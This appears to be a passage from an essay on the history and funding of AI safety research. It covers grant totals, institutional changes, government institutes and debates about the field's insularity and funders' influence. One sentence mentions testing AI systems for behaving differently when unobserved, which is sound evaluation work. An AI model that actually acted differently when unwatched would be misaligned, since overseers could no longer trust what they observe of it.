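| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Farquhar's total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

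The table's total for 2017 is lower than Farquhar's headline forecast mainly because it leaves out the $1 million he guessed for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rational thinking. About $400,000 of the difference remains unexplained. Farquhar also wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, but his list has 45 entries at about 33 organisations. He seems to have swapped the figures for ethics and outreach, which the table here combines. None of this changes the conclusion that the field was tiny and growing fast.

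Across all kinds of work, universities spent about 44% of the 2016 total, nonprofits 32% and companies 24%. Strategy's share of spending had fallen from 46% to 23% in two years. Farquhar thought this was probably because it was less clear how to train people for non-technical work, and he worried that nobody would be ready to advise policymakers on long-run questions.

Weeks after he published, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. That was $10 million a year, nearly as much as his forecast for the whole field. The grant would hardly have changed his forecast, though, because he counted only spending on safety staff, which he expected to be $450,000 at OpenAI in 2017. Anyone counting grants would have added the full $30 million at once. Some later estimates of the field's size count spending on staff and others count grants, so they can differ by tens of millions of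 dollars for the same year.

### After the university grants

Farquhar warned that the field might face a "funding cliff" in 2018, when FLI's first academic grants and some of FHI's money would run out. Many professors did face one, because FLI's second round of grants was less than a third the size of the first and funded only work on AGI. The field as a whole kept growing. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, roughly four times Farquhar's forecast for 2017. Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University.

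Researchers were also moving to companies, and several had already left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI by the time of Farquhar's count. He pointed out that someone who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his figures, without necessarily producing ten times as much. A later estimate, made in much the same way, put the 2023 cost of safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture at $32 million (range $19 million to $54 million). This was about twenty times Farquhar's estimate for companies in 2016, and it probably allowed too little for computing.

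Companies can withdraw support as easily as donors can. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a new "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Leike. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both left.

Researchers outside the companies depended mostly on two funders. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave only about $4.3 million, but it mattered to individuals because it made small grants, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety. Researchers rejected by Open Philanthropy could apply there, but the fund was not fully independent, since about 40% of its income in 2022 had come from Open Philanthropy.

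In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, launched its Future Fund, which was another large donor to the field for a few months. Estimates of what the fund gave to AI safety by August range from $18.7 million to $32 million. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August. The fund had briefly made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but its collapse left some organisations worse off than if they had never received its money.

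FHI closed on 16 April 2024. By the institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. In 2014 FHI had struggled because donors attached conditions to their money. By 2024 far more money was available for its subject, but the university would not let it raise any. MIRI had by then put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. FHI and MIRI had made up the whole field in Farquhar's 2014 figures, and neither was still mainly doing the work he had counted.

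Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and reorganised its work into 13 themed funds, each open to several donors. It had relied mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The change could make AI safety less dependent on them, but only if other donors contribute comparable amounts.

### Governments and the newest totals

Governments spent almost nothing on AI safety research in 2017. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union set up their own bodies. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one also dropped "Safety" from its name that year.

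| Source of money | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $205 million | January 2024 to late 2025 | Everything it funds under "navigating transformative AI" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million | 2025 | All its causes |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £50 million | Each year | The whole institute |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years | Announced budget |
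| Australian institute | A$29.9 million | Four years | Announced budget |
| Safety teams at four companies | About $32 million | 2023 | Estimated staff and running costs |

The first figure comes from Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. It is much larger than Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety alone, which was between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on how people classify its grants. Only the company estimate is comparable with Farquhar's figures, and it is three years old. No company publishes a total for safety research, and one would be hard to define because the same method can make a chatbot both safer and easier to sell.

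Philanthropic and government funding are roughly comparable per year. The three government institutes in the table together cost about $75 million a year, while Coefficient Giving alone gave a little over $100 million. But the institutes also employ civil servants to test commercial models and advise ministers, so Farquhar would have counted only part of their spending.

In mid-2026 one writer published a dataset of 323 events in the field since 2005 and concluded from it that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023. The dataset lists about $415 million in philanthropic grants, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a fund set up by AI companies. Government money exceeded philanthropy in 2023 largely because the writer counted Britain's entire £100 million, worth about $125 million, in that year. At the British institute's later rate of £50 million a year, Britain's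 funding would have been less than the roughly $80 million that Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave to AI safety.

The compiler's philanthropic total is also too low, because it includes only $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, whose yearly totals add up to about $304 million. Some of the government money came from private donors, including $5 million of a $20 million NSF programme. Governments have become major funders since 2023, and researchers depend less on philanthropists than they did in 2017, but the evidence does not show that governments now provide most of the money.

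The compiler sensibly kept separate a further $268.5 million that private investors put into five start-ups. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million of this, and the other four raised $218.5 million. Much of the money that went to those four pays for products that protect ordinary business software from attack. Investors also expect a return, so the total is a poor measure of spending to prevent a catastrophe.

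### A shared culture

With so few funders, it is reasonable to ask whether they also decided what the field believed and studied. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues addressed part of this question in a 2024 paper, which they also presented at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. They described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

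A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, follow career advice from an effective altruist organisation, learn from a forum which problems matter and then join an AI company. At each step the student meets people who already agree that extinction is the main danger, so nobody has to tell the student what to think. Ahmed and colleagues argued that FTX's grants strengthened this network and that the network survived the loss of the money.

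The account fits much of the field's history, including the donors who first heard of MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine AI ethics or other neighbouring communities in depth. Economists and physicists also have favourite journals, prizes and career paths. Without a comparison, the study can explain how ideas spread among safety researchers, but it can't show whether the field is more closed than others or whether its ideas are wrong.

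### The argument about eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a much harsher argument in 2024. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in different ways, to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or the settlement of space. Longtermism holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

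Their evidence is mostly historical. They trace links between thinkers and organisations in these movements and earlier advocates of eugenics, and point to a shared interest in IQ and in creating superior minds. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, has a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* that presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

The best-known reply, Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that people in Silicon Valley often share assumptions they don't notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will transform the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or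 settle other planets. On Brennan's view, the real dispute is factual, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will give it priority whatever they think about the distant future.

Brennan is right about this, and the funding history supports him. Karnofsky could have been wrong to put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10%, but eugenics played no part in his case for the grants. An idea's origins can't settle whether it is true, though they can give people a reason to check whose interests it serves. But Brennan's reply is mostly about Torres's wider writing on longtermism, so it does little to answer the historical claims.

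Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. They say engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety. This is a serious problem for FLI's second grant round, which was about AGI safety. Researchers can still test general-purpose systems for particular failures, such as behaving differently when nobody is watching, and may find faults, but they can't establish this way that a system is safe for every use.

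### Criticism of the field's insularity

More recent critics have focused on how the field works now. According to Transformer, AI safety researchers left universities to gain speed and computing power, but gave up outside scrutiny. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, which had largely built the field.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. He now heads safety at the US government's centre for AI standards and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These personal ties resemble those around Open Philanthropy's grants in 2015 and 2017, but they now include a regulator's technical adviser. They create possible conflicts of interest,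 though Transformer's sources generally said that people handled them in good faith.

The argument that funders influence research topics relies largely on the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks knows the field well, but he favours other kinds of research, and his Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Some specialists in language processing complained that newcomers reinvented existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream conferences. Not every lab kept following the trend, as Google DeepMind later cut back some of its interpretability work.

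Safety researchers have a practical defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time when models change so quickly. It is also easier to hire people whose work you already know. The field is not closed to newcomers either. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years. But the same few donors fund much of the training, and researchers can post a preprint quickly and still send it to an outside reviewer afterwards.

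The most direct evidence of pressure on researchers concerns companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects researchers were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper they can't publish. This is one anonymous account, but it describes how an employer could influence research without forbidding a subject. Philanthropists don't usually edit the papers they fund, though they can refuse to renew a grant.

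In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, or from about 35 a year to about 1,290, and overtook ethics papers.

| Finding | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harms that affect society directly | 11% | 78% |
| Mention race | 8 of 2,182 | Not given in the summary of results |

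Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. Silva attributes this to a definition of safety that treats extinction as a catastrophe and racism as a lesser problem called bias.

Part of the result follows from the classification. The models had to put each paper in one class, and their instructions defined ethics to include discrimination and safety to mean misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racist software would therefore count as ethics however its authors described it. But a safety paper could still have mentioned race, for example when testing whether a filter for dangerous requests wrongly blocks some groups more often than others. Almost none did, which is good evidence of a gap. The study didn't trace who paid for the papers, so it doesn't show that funders caused the gap.

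### Whether papers followed the money

The compiler of the 2026 dataset compared funding with publications and found a large mismatch. By the compiler's count, researchers posted 351 safety papers to a leading preprint server in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, while Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to $28 million in 2024. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its recorded grants would predict, and governance had more money than its papers would predict. If funders decided what people studied, funding and publications should have matched much more closely.

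The dataset is one person's work, and several entries that bear on this comparison do not survive checking.

| Entry in the dataset | Problem |
|---|---|
| Interpretability received $1.04 million in grants | Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023 alone |
| Governance money rose about 46-fold between 2018 and 2023 | The yearly figures skip 2019, when CSET received its $55 million |
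| The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42.3 million in 2023 | This covers all its causes, and about $30 million went to AI safety |
| Berkeley's centre received $5.6 million over two years | The grant lasted five years |

The first error matters most. Adding the EleutherAI grant raises interpretability funding from $1.04 million to about $3.6 million and lowers the factor of 37 to about 10. Adding the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire would close the gap. The dataset also leaves out what Anthropic and other companies spend on their own interpretability teams, which may be the largest sum. The mismatch in governance is simpler to explain, because policy institutes often publish reports on their own websites rather than on a preprint server.

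The fall in Open Philanthropy's spending is also smaller than it looks. Its 2021 figure includes grants to be spent over several years, such as more than $11 million for Berkeley's centre, and its own estimate for 2024 was about $50 million. Even so, the number of papers grew more than tenfold in four years, and no plausible correction to the grant figures would show as large an increase. Companies, governments and universities must have paid for much of the growth, and some researchers moved into the field because language models had become interesting.

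This counts against the idea that a few philanthropists directed the whole field, but they could still have influenced it through training. Field-building is the largest category in the dataset, at $326 million, and includes fellowships, courses and large government programmes. If a donor pays for a fellowship and the fellow then spends three years on interpretability, the dataset records the money under field-building and the papers under interpretability. Somebody could test for this influence by tracking what grant recipients published, but the compiler did not try, and recorded recipients only in free-text notes.
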